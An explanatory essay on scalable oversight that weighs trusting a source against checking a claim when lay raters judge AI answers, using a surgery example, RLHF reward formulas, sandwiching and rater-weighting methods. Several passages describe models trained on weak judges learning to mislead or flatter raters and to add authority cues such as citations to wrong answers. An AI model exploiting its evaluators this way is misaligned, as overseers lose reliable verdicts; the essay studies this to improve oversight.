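# Trusting the source or checking the claim when supervising stronger AI systems

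## Two ways to judge a claim from a stronger AI

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. In practice, the work is often a small clerical task, such as marking answers right or wrong. Suppose a company pays someone with no medical training to mark an AI system's answer to a surgery question. The question is what a surgeon should do next for a stable 60-year-old patient with a fever, pain low on the left side, and a scan showing a six-centimetre abscess beside an inflamed pouch in the wall of the colon. The AI recommends antibiotics and a drain, which a radiologist inserts through the skin, and gives a paragraph of reasons. The answer is right, but the rater doesn't know enough medicine to tell by reading it.

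Examiners write such questions so that the wrong options tempt people who know a little. *SurgiQ* (Al-Naji, Fazzari and colleagues, 2026) collects 13,055 four-option surgery questions from textbooks, papers and exam material, and reports that even strong models make confident mistakes on options that sound clinically plausible. The wrong options in the abscess case would be right for other patients. Antibiotics alone would suit a patient with a much smaller abscess, and an emergency operation would suit one whose bowel had burst.

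The rater can rely on *source trust*, which means believing a claim because of who made or endorsed it. For example, the screen may show that a surgeon approved the answer, the answer may cite a surgical society's guideline, or the rater may know that this model got nine of its last ten surgery questions right. Titles, institutions, "expert" labels and citations are *authority cues*, visible signs of standing that invite source trust. Going by the source takes only a few seconds, but its typical failure is that the rater accepts the source's mistakes without any warning. A cue can also mislead. The cited guideline may recommend something else, and a rater who only notices the citation won't find out.

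The rater can instead make a *content check*, testing the claim by examining its evidence, reasoning or consequences. For the abscess, the rater would open the guideline, look up the terms, and ask whether the stated reasons favour a drain over an operation. This could easily take half an hour, and a careful rater who lacks the background can still get it wrong. A layperson might find an accurate page saying that antibiotics alone cure small abscesses of this sort, overlook the word "small", and mark the right answer wrong. If the AI had recommended the wrong operation in fluent prose, the same rater might have followed every sentence without noticing what was missing.

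Trusting the source and checking the claim overlap more than their definitions suggest. A rater who opens the guideline is trusting the surgical society behind it, and nearly every content check by a layperson eventually depends on trusting some source. But it still matters whether anyone examined the claim before trusting a source.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

A wrong mark on one surgery question can have effects beyond that question because developers train models on these marks. The rater is then a *judge*, the general term for a person, an AI system or a combination of the two whose verdict on an output is used in training, testing or monitoring.

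The best-known method for turning verdicts into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, many thousands of times over. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a second network that reads a question and an answer and puts out a single number, r, as a prediction of how well raters would like that answer. In the usual version they adjust it until the gap between two scores matches how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

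P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean that raters are equally likely to pick either answer. A lead of one point means that they pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The original model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the original model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. People read few of these answers. The reward model replaces the raters and reproduces whatever habits they had.

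Raters' random errors mostly average out over thousands of comparisons, but a bias they share does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lay raters prefer a correct surgery answer to an otherwise similar incorrect one 55% of the time, and prefer an answer with a citation to one without 60% of the time, regardless of what the answer says. If we run the formula backwards, correctness adds ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 points of reward, while a citation adds ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. If the two effects simply add, a wrong answer with a citation outscores a right answer without one. Adding a reference to every answer is also much easier than learning surgery, so the model will learn to do that.

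A weak judge is a safety problem as well as a quality problem. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, point out that RLHF depends on people judging outputs accurately, and that once models become more capable than their judges, unreliable feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good, such as misleading information and flattery. According to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), an imperfect training reward can lead a model to exploit its evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when it is wrong. Software partly avoids this problem because a computer can run code to test whether it works, but no such test exists for most answers about surgery or for a financial analysis.

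Source trust has a further drawback in training that doesn't show up in a count of correct verdicts. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 90 are right. A rater who knows the model's record and approves everything gives 90 correct verdicts but catches none of the ten errors. This is *deference*, adopting another party's answer without an independent check. A second rater examines each answer and judges good and bad answers alike with 80% accuracy. This rater gives only 80 correct verdicts, but rejects eight of the ten errors, along with 18 good answers. The first policy is better for a patient who just needs the likelier answer today, but it is worthless for training because approving every answer provides no information about which ones were wrong. Much of the disagreement over trusting a stronger source comes from failing to distinguish between choosing an answer to act on and training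 a model.

### Supervising a system that outruns its judges

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for making good use of limited human supervision. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues focus instead on overseeing systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". More rater hours would ease a shortage of supervision but do little when raters lack the necessary skill, since a thousand lay raters may all miss the same detail. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also suggest merely getting through more outputs.

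Bowman and colleagues wrote that systems that broadly exceed human abilities did not yet exist. By late 2026, the situation they were preparing for had arrived in many fields. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The comparison took place in a controlled simulation, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), so it is weaker evidence of how the system would perform in a working clinic. It is still good evidence that the system would outperform a lay rater, who starts far below the physicians. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation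 group METR, that models' skills relevant to AI research and development are also growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

AI's lead over people is uneven across tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review's account of the same METR update, says that models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring arguments is close to what an AI judge has to do, so having another AI do all the judging does not obviously solve the problem.

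Researchers can't tell whether a method of supervision worked if nobody can tell the good answers from the bad. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way around this problem called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. Cotra's main example was health advice. The language model GPT-3 seemed to have learned enough about medicine to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to write like a random internet user.

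Bowman and colleagues turned this into an experimental design. The non-experts understand the task and mean well, but lack some of the knowledge needed to do it or to check it. They work with the model, using the technique the researchers are studying, until they are confident that it performs well. Experts step in only after that, to grade how well the non-experts did. If the technique failed, the researchers revise it and repeat the process. The aim is a technique reliable enough that non-experts could use it once, without experts grading the outcome, and be right to trust the result.

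During supervision, the design bars any help from the experts, including anything they have already written. For the abscess question, the lay raters could not consult a guideline or call a surgeon. They could still question the model from several angles and accept only answers that it gives consistently, with consistent and reasonable-sounding evidence. Bowman and colleagues suggest this tactic without promising that it always works. With surgeons and textbooks out of reach, the only source left to trust is the model under supervision, so a sandwiching test partly measures whether people can get reliable answers from a knowledgeable source without simply believing it. Researchers often use an exam's answer key in place of the experts, as Bowman and colleagues did in their own first trial of the design.

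The same structure applies to people who tell an AI in plain language what software to write but cannot read the code. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) sets up this case as a sandwich, in which the expert evaluators take no part in building the software.

It is unclear how much success in such a test would prove. One commenter on Cotra's post compared sandwiching to a business owner drawing up a contract with a lawyer, where the owner knows the goal but not the law, and the lawyer the reverse. The commenter observed that people have faced this problem for centuries, and an owner who also knows contract law still usually gets a better contract. Sandwiching also needs people who are more capable than the model, and general physicians no longer are on complex diagnosis. The true answer then has to come from another source, such as a biopsy or what later happened to the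 patient. Cotra replied to this limitation that if the same tools work for people at several levels of skill and in several fields, there is no particular reason to expect them to stop working just past the best human. That is reasonable, but it offers little reassurance about a model that has passed the best human and can produce wrong arguments more convincing than any the raters met in testing.

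As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### What there is to trust in a source

"The answer comes from an expert" can mean several things, some much more useful to a rater than others. A *credential* is a qualification from an institution, such as a surgeon's board certificate. It shows that the holder once met a standard, perhaps twenty years ago or in another branch of surgery. A *reputation* is what other people believe about the source. Those beliefs may come from long experience or from people repeating each other, and an outsider can seldom tell which. A *track record* is measured past accuracy on similar questions, such as a surgeon's verdicts matching the confirmed diagnosis in 188 of 200 cases.

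AI systems have all of these too. A model that passed a medical licensing exam has something like a credential, and a model that everybody in the office uses has a reputation. The track record is generally the most useful of these to a judge, because it bears directly on how likely the next answer is to be right. But somebody had to know the true answers to measure it, so a track record is a form of source trust that depends on other people's earlier content checks. It also applies only if the new question resembles the old ones. A model that is right on 94% of routine cases may be right on half of the unusual ones, where a developer most wants supervision.

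Judges can also misuse a good source by trusting it too much or too little. Suppose the lay rater has an AI assistant that comments on each surgery answer. *Over-reliance* is following an adviser into an error that the judge would not have made alone. This happens if the assistant calls the drain a mistake and the rater, who would have marked the answer right, marks it wrong. *Under-reliance* is rejecting or ignoring an adviser who is right. This happens if the assistant correctly says that the drain is standard care and the rater disregards it. An error that the rater would have made anyway is not over-reliance, so measuring over-reliance requires knowing how raters do without help.

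*READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, lists over-reliance among the central failures of human review. Telling raters to be more sceptical works poorly on its own, because blanket scepticism leads them to reject good advice along with bad. Jain and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, add that over-reliance often comes from sensibly weighing effort against benefit. A rater who is paid the same for a two-minute verdict as for a thirty-minute one has little reason to open the guideline.

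### Where the choice comes up

Developers already face the choice between judging the source and judging the content when they pick raters, whom they can select by diploma or by how they score on questions with known answers. The market leans towards diplomas. A feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), describes data companies advertising their experts' impressive CVs. One of these companies, Mercor, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

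The same choice arises in rating instructions, which may give credit for any citation or only for one that supports the sentence it follows. It also arises when a model fetches documents, finds that a hospital's page and an anonymous forum post disagree, and has to weigh where each came from against what each argues. When the judge is itself an AI, the developer decides whether that judge sees who wrote an answer. A label reading "written by a surgeon" could be useful evidence, or it could be something a model under training learns to imitate. Designers of assistants for human raters similarly choose whether the assistant gives a verdict for the rater to believe or search results for the rater to read.

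Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, seems to be an attempt to judge claims without relying on their source. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the judge as assessing the arguments rather than the underlying task. A lay rater could therefore, in principle, decide the abscess question by seeing which side's argument held up. Whether that works depends partly on whether a good enough argument makes the speaker's standing irrelevant, or "screens it off", and partly on whether a layperson can recognise a good argument about surgery.

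## Whether a good argument makes the speaker's authority irrelevant

The best-known case for ignoring the speaker once the argument is available is *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI. In its opening example, Arthur hears two surprising claims about rocks, one from Barry, a famous geologist, and the other from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Neither gives any reasons, and Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. This seems sensible, since he has only the speakers to judge by.

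Arthur then hears two surprising claims about physics, this time with reasons. David gives a detailed explanation with references, while Ernie's explanation contains several leaps of faith. Both men say they have given the best explanation they can. Arthur again assigns a 90% probability to David's claim and 10% to Ernie's.

Authority and argument no longer seem to be worth the same once Arthur gets the information he was missing in each case. Suppose Barry and Charles write out equally good, full technical cases with references that check out, and David and Ernie turn out to have much the same credentials. Charles is now nearly as credible as Barry, but the gap between David and Ernie hasn't changed. Yudkowsky concludes that someone who knows only the authority still wants to hear the argument, but someone who fully knows the argument has very little left to learn from the authority.

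### The chain from truth to expert belief

Yudkowsky explains the difference with a causal chain:

truth → quality of the argument → expert belief

If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who see those arguments come to believe it. An outsider who learns only that an expert believes the claim can reason backwards along the chain: there is probably a good argument, so the claim is probably true. An outsider who already knows how good the argument is gains nothing from the expert's belief. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given",

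P(true | argument, expert belief) = P(true | argument)

One piece of evidence *screens off* another when, once the first is known, the second no longer changes the probability of the claim. Weatherson, in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, takes the idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and illustrates it with a detective. Fingerprints at a crime scene are evidence of guilt because they show the suspect was there. If the detective already knows the suspect was there at the time, the fingerprints are no further evidence of guilt.

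Some invented numbers show the effect for the surgery rater. Suppose that half of an AI system's recommendations are right, and that 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones have a good argument. A surgeon endorses 95% of the recommendations that have a good argument and 10% of those that don't. Knowing only that the surgeon endorses a recommendation raises the probability that it is right from 50% to 76%. Knowing that it has a good argument raises the probability to 82%, and it stays at 82% whether the surgeon endorses or rejects the recommendation.

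Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. The truth of a claim affects what experts believe only through the evidence and arguments for it.
2. The judge has the whole argument, including everything the expert relied on.
3. The judge can tell how good the argument is.
4. So once the judge has assessed the argument, the expert's belief no longer changes the probability that the claim is true.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about how often the premises hold. Yudkowsky grants that they never hold perfectly. If Arthur can't follow a technical argument, it is only "impressive noises" to him, and he has to go back to judging the speaker. A good authority is also more likely to know about counterevidence missing from the argument, and judging a single step may take intuitions built over thirty years of practice. For these reasons, he would be slightly more inclined to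 believe a statement about probability theory from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than the same statement from himself. But he thinks a strong argument easily outweighs this advantage, and notes that he once found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

The usual explanation for why argument screens off authority, rather than the reverse, is that evidence mostly shapes what experts believe. Experts often change their minds in response to new evidence, and doing so doesn't change the evidence. If experts decided what counts as a good argument, authority would seem to screen off argument instead, and anyone who knew what the experts believed could ignore their reasons. In the invented numbers, recommendations that the surgeon endorses are right 82% of the time when they have a good argument and only 11% of the time when they don't, so the argument still matters once the endorsement is known.

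But the reply doesn't cover the very common case where the expert knows more than the argument contains. A surgeon who has treated five hundred abscesses may defend a recommendation in three sentences, which contain only a small part of what convinced the surgeon. The surgeon's confidence may summarize all of that experience better than the three sentences do. Most people can't put into words everything that led them to a belief, so a judge rarely has the "whole argument" that the second step requires.

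Weatherson examines a more radical reversal, the view that a rational person's judgment screens off the evidence behind it. The view concerns people's own judgments, but it matters for a rater who knows that they judge badly. In one of his cases, a traveller with a terrible sense of direction hears nine experts agree on which way to turn and reaches the same conclusion. If judgments screen off evidence, the experts no longer count, and the traveller is left with only their own judgment, which is usually wrong. Weatherson thinks the view is false and the traveller can go on relying on the experts. That seems right, because a rater who is bad at medicine has reason to discount their own verdict but can still take into account what a surgeon said.

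### When the judge can't assess the argument

The third step causes the most trouble for supervision. Suppose the surgery rater can't tell whether an argument is good, only whether it sounds convincing. Good arguments sound convincing to this rater 80% of the time and bad ones 60% of the time. With the other numbers as before, a convincing argument now raises the probability that the recommendation is right from 50% to just 55%. The surgeon's endorsement still raises it to 76%, and the two together raise it to 78%. This rater therefore learns much more from the surgeon's authority than from the argument, which reverses the earlier ranking.

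In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, Scott Alexander (2019) describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory when he was young. It seemed so obviously correct that he hardly bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed obviously correct too, as did the rebuttals of the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He ended up accepting what professors of archaeology say about ancient history and refusing to let a clever argument move him at all. He reasoned that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, then the fact that an argument convinces him is no evidence either way.

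This reasoning is sound, but it depends on the claim that false arguments convince people as often as true ones. Alexander makes that claim about notoriously deceptive fields that he knows little about, and he still trusts his own reasoning in most others. He also thinks that only people who never learn this kind of helplessness can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong. Debates between AI systems raise the same difficulty, since a dishonest argument may have a flaw that nobody can find.

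Alexander finally got out of this confusion by reading other pseudohistorians. He found them nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but noticed that their theories contradicted each other. If the story of Noah's flood recalled the loss of Atlantis, for instance, it couldn't also recall a shift in the Earth's orbit. He could check the content of the theories this way without knowing anything about the ancient Near East. He still couldn't tell which theory was right, but he learned that his feeling of being convinced was little evidence that a theory was true.

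John Hardwig goes further in favour of deference in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He considers a layperson who has not done the research behind an expert's claim, lacks the training to do it, can't judge the merits of the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. He argues that the layperson's belief in the claim can still be rational if they have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for it. Otherwise, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what they believed.

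He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can raise objections but should let the expert judge them, and may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems sound. A patient whose doctors disagree shouldn't read up on the illness and then make their own diagnosis. By this standard, a lay rater who spends half an hour with the surgical guideline and then overrules the surgeon is making a mistake.

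Experts, like laypeople, have to rely on others. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, from a series of experiments that cost perhaps $10 million. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. The physicists then split into five groups, examined millions of photographs and measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Nobody has the whole argument, so even a qualified physicist who reads the paper carefully is trusting many people.

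Hardwig allows a layperson to reject an expert who is biased, lying or covering up for colleagues. He says these facts matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the arguments directly. So people have more reason to ask about the source when they are less able to check the content. Raters of AI systems should take this seriously, because training on their approval gives a model something like a stake in their verdicts.

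### What a novice can find out about rival experts

When experts disagree, Hardwig has little to offer. If a layperson can't rank the experts, they should suspend belief or choose on grounds that are admittedly not rational. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can do better. He lists five kinds of evidence about two rival experts:

- the arguments that they give for their own views and against each other's
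- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of their expertise by third parties, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman separates *esoteric* statements, whose truth a novice can't determine, from *exoteric* statements, which a novice can check. The abscess's six-centimetre size might be exoteric for the lay rater, who can read it in the scan report, but whether an abscess that size calls for a drain is esoteric. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, and the novice usually can't tell how strongly those statements support the conclusion either, so an argument seldom gives the novice direct justification for believing its conclusion.

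A novice who can't judge whether an expert's answers are correct may still learn from them indirectly. Suppose one expert answers every point the other raises, while the other leaves several points unanswered. Goldman thinks this pattern is some sign that the first has greater expertise. The novice is then using the argument as evidence about the speaker, and trusting the speaker on that basis. This is one way a layperson's attempt to check a claim turns back into trusting the source.

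Speakers can also exploit listeners who judge them by their quick, smooth replies, since these may come from practice at debating rather than mastery of the subject. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as there is for expert witnesses in court. Training an AI model on raters' approval creates something like that market.

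Agreement among experts may be worth less than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as the guru. More generally, if expert X believes a claim, the agreement of a second expert Y adds support only if

P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is false)

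If Y follows X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement adds no support for X's claim, even though Y sometimes disagrees. Y's agreement does add support if Y ran a separate experiment, or listened to X's reasons and looked hard for objections before agreeing. Similarly, a panel of ten AI judges that learned from much the same text may make the same mistakes, and then their agreement is little better evidence than one judge's opinion.

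Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats a diploma as a kind of agreement, because the people who award it are satisfied that the holder uses the right methods and accepts the basic facts of the field. If the whole field shares a bias, its diplomas will not reveal that bias.

Signs of bias in a particular expert are often easier for a novice to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company funding. Some of this gap may exist because companies choose more promising drugs to test, but it is still a good reason for readers who can't assess the trials to ask who paid for them.

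Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices who can't answer a question themselves can sometimes check an expert's answer later, because a claim can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can judge it) later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Likewise, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that a repair worked. After enough such successes, the novice has good grounds to trust the expert on the next question, and perhaps to trust people whom that expert has trained or recommends.

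This seems to me a sound answer to the claim that lay trust must be blind, though a limited one.

Goldman notes that jurors can't collect witnesses' track records. Many answers also never become easy to check. A patient may recover after the wrong treatment, for example, and nobody sees what a different treatment would have done.

### Replacing one's own reasons

A judge who has found a reliable authority still has to decide what to do with their own opinion. In *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski (2012) argues that the authority's belief should replace the person's other reasons instead of being added to them. She models this *preemption* thesis on the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. A second condition is that the person has reason to adopt the belief whatever its content, so if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe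 the opposite too. The justification is the person's own careful judgment that following the authority is more likely to give them beliefs that survive their reflection.

A small calculation shows the appeal of preemption and where it goes too far. Suppose a surgeon marks answers correctly 95% of the time, a lay rater does so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the surgeon is right about 93% of the time, so the rater should always side with the surgeon, and weighing the reasons afresh each time can only do harm. But when they agree, the surgeon is right about 97% of the time. The rater's opinion should therefore never change the verdict, but it does give a little information about how confident to be, which preemption ignores.

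Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, argues that preemption gives bad results, particularly when the aim is to understand something. A medical student who replaces every reason for draining an abscess with "the surgeon says so" has a true belief but doesn't know what to do for the next patient. Lackey (2016), in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, rejects any general policy of either replacing one's own reasons with the authority's belief or adding that belief to them. Much of the debate also concerns authorities who make obvious mistakes. If a doctor who has always been sensible suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day, the content of the advice shows that the patient should stop treating that doctor as an authority.

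Preemption still has defenders. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower version, on which a layperson can rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what duties people might still have towards those who know more if the preemption thesis is false.

If a rater lets the judgment of the model under supervision fully replace their own, they will approve whatever it says, and their verdicts will be useless for training. A rater who defers in the same way to an independent surgeon doesn't have this problem, because the surgeon can reject the model's answers. Zagzebski's thesis is therefore much easier to accept for the second rater, even if the model and the surgeon are equally accurate.

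### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics comes closest to judging arguments on their merits, but even there, people often rely on an author's reputation instead of checking the proof. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described a case from his own work in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied one of his papers in seminars and used it in their work, but none of them noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky found the mistake himself around 1999 and proved a weaker lemma that was enough for the applications. He thought the oversight was no accident, because hardly anyone checks a technical argument in detail when it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct.

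A second case lasted longer. In 1998 the mathematician Carlos Simpson published an argument that a result by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov could not be true. Simpson couldn't point to the mistake in their proof, so it was unclear which paper was wrong. Both authors had strong reputations by then, and Voevodsky went on believing the result until 2013, when he accepted that it was wrong. The readers in these cases were experts who had the full argument and could have checked it, as lay raters can't, but for years the authors' standing gave them a reason not to check.

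Voevodsky's remedy was to have computers check proofs. In a *proof assistant*, such as the program Lean, the author writes the statement and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program tests whether each step follows from the rules. If the program accepts the proof, it makes no difference whether the author was Voevodsky, Charles or an AI system. This is the limiting case of screening off, because the argument is complete and the judge can tell whether it is valid without understanding it.

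Some trust remains, because people still rely on the checking program and its basic axioms. A greater practical worry is whether the formal statement says what the author meant. Take the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A correct version says:

For every whole number N, there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime.

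A careless author might write this instead:

For every whole number N, there is a number p such that, if p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime.

The second version is trivially true. If p = 0, then p is never greater than N, so the condition after "if" is never met. A proof assistant would rightly accept a one-line proof, which would prove nothing about twin primes. Someone who knows both the mathematics and the formal language has to read the statement to catch the error. This is usually far less work than checking a long proof, though the statement may depend on many definitions that also need reading. Nobody knows how to write a comparable formal statement of "this patient needs a drain", so the method doesn't extend to most of what lay raters judge.

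### An authority cue under training pressure

Outside mathematics, judges often see an authority cue before they see anything they can check. A simple model shows how much such a cue is worth and how training can destroy its value. Suppose that the cue appears on 80% of true answers and 20% of false ones. Its *likelihood ratio* is the first figure divided by the second, which is 4. To update on the cue, a judge multiplies the odds that the answer is true by this ratio:

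odds after seeing the cue = odds before × P(cue | true) / P(cue | false)

If true and false answers are equally common, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, so it is reasonable for a judge to trust the cue.

Now suppose developers train the model on this judge's verdicts. The cue is easy to add, so it spreads to false answers, as did the citations that lay raters rewarded in the surgery example. The table shows what happens if the judge doesn't adjust.

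| False answers with the cue | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an answer with the cue is true | What the judge believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 60% | 1.33 | 57% | 80% |
| 80% | 1 | 50% | 80% |

By the last row, the cue no longer helps to tell true answers from false ones. Out of 100 true and 100 false answers, a judge who approves everything with the cue and rejects everything without it used to give 160 correct verdicts and now gives 100, no better than tossing a coin. The judge still believes that answers without the cue are only 20% likely to be true, when half of them are.

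An expert label was originally useful evidence for the judge because an expert had to be convinced before the label appeared. Once the model can write the label itself, training acts on the label directly, and expert belief no longer connects the label to the truth. Barry's reputation as a geologist is informative to Arthur partly because Charles can't simply claim it. A cue like this can therefore keep its value if the model has no control over it, for example if a surgeon outside the training process has to read and sign each answer.

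Content checks are open to the same pressure. A weak judge relies partly on how convincing an answer sounds, and training can make false answers sound as convincing as true ones. Even references that check out, as Barry's and Charles's did, may be cherry-picked. How well a check withstands this pressure depends on how hard it is for a false answer to pass. A proof assistant is at one extreme because it should never accept a false formal statement, and a lay rater's impression of a paragraph about surgery is near the other.

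A judge who only counts cues can't easily detect the change. In the example, the share of all answers that carry the cue rises from 50% to 80% during training. But the judge would also expect 80% if every answer had become true, because the cue used to appear on 80% of true answers. A judge who relied on the old rates would therefore conclude that the model had stopped making mistakes. To discover that it hadn't, someone would have to check the accuracy of a sample of the new answers without using the cue.

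## Expert raters and expert-written answer keys

Developers usually want an expert to check that sample. They can choose experts by diploma, which takes minutes to verify and looks good to clients. Choosing by test score takes more work because someone first has to write the questions and establish the answers.

### Diplomas and test scores

A credential in the right field can make a very large difference to accuracy. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published *GPQA*, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had a doctorate in the question's field, or were working towards one, answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they later recognised. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Blind guessing among the four options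 would give 25%. AI models overtook the experts on these questions in 2024, so the scores are out of date as a measure of AI, but they are still a good indication of how little an intelligent outsider gains from half an hour of searching.

The outsiders also had impressive credentials, but in the wrong subject. A company that offers "PhD-level raters" is therefore promising very little unless it also matches each rater's field to the question.

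Credentials are much less useful for choosing among people who all have them. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings predicted performance poorly.

A developer can combine a rater's credentials with their test results. For example, suppose surgeons typically mark 85% of answers correctly and lay raters 60%. One surgeon and one lay rater each take a 20-question test, and each gets 16 right. That score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so it makes sense to give the group averages some weight. If the developer counts each group average as 20 additional questions, the surgeon's estimated accuracy is (17 + 16)/40, or 83%, and the lay rater's is (12 + 16)/40, or 70%. If both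 go on to get 160 right out of 200, the same calculation gives 80% and 78%, so the credential then makes almost no difference to the estimate.

Test scores can also misstate a rater's accuracy. The test may be easier than the real work, and an old score will understate the ability of lay raters who have since improved with practice. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, a rater who never makes a mistake will score 90%, and a rater who shares the test-writer's misconceptions may score higher.

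### How much each vote should count

Knowing how accurate the raters are tells a developer what to do when they disagree. Suppose each rater judges whether an answer is right or wrong, right and wrong answers are equally common, and the raters make their mistakes independently. The best rule is then to give a rater with accuracy p a weight equal to the log-odds of being correct,

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

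and to side with the greater total weight. A rater with accuracy 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, one with 0.8 has 1.39, and one with 0.7 has 0.85.

Suppose a surgeon marks the abscess answer wrong and two lay raters, each with accuracy 0.7, mark it right. The lay raters' combined weight is 1.69. A surgeon with accuracy 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, which outvotes them, and will be right in about 62% of such disagreements. A surgeon with accuracy 0.8 has a weight of 1.39, so the lay raters prevail and will be right about 58% of the time. Knowing that one rater is a surgeon doesn't settle the disagreement, because a board certificate doesn't show whether the surgeon's accuracy is 0.8 or 0.9.

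The same reasoning gives rough weights for the experts and non-experts in GPQA. With four options, and wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the weight becomes ln(3p / (1 − p)). That is 1.72 for the experts at 65% and 0.44 for the non-experts at 34%, so four non-experts who agree just outweigh one expert. This probably gives the non-experts too much weight, because examiners write wrong options to be tempting, and four people may agree because the same wrong option misled them all.

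### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Often there are no known answers to test raters on. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene dealt with this case in 1979, in a paper whose main example was a group of anaesthetists judging whether patients were fit for a general anaesthetic. The doctors disagreed and nobody had the true answers. The Dawid-Skene method estimates each rater's reliability and the most likely answers together:

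1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Score each rater against the provisional answers.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the raters with better scores.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The full version estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake, so it can distinguish a lenient rater, who approves most wrong answers, from a harsh one, who rejects many right answers.

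It may seem surprising that this works at all, since no one ever looks up a correct answer. The reason is that accurate raters agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do, as long as their mistakes are independent. Suppose A is a surgeon with accuracy 0.9, and B and C are lay raters with accuracy 0.7. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(A and B agree) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

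The figure for A and C is also 66%, and for B and C it is 58%. A developer who sees only those three percentages can recover the accuracies. If a stands for 2p − 1, the agreement between two raters is (1 + a₁a₂)/2. The three percentages then give

- a(A) × a(B) = 0.32
- a(A) × a(C) = 0.32
- a(B) × a(C) = 0.16

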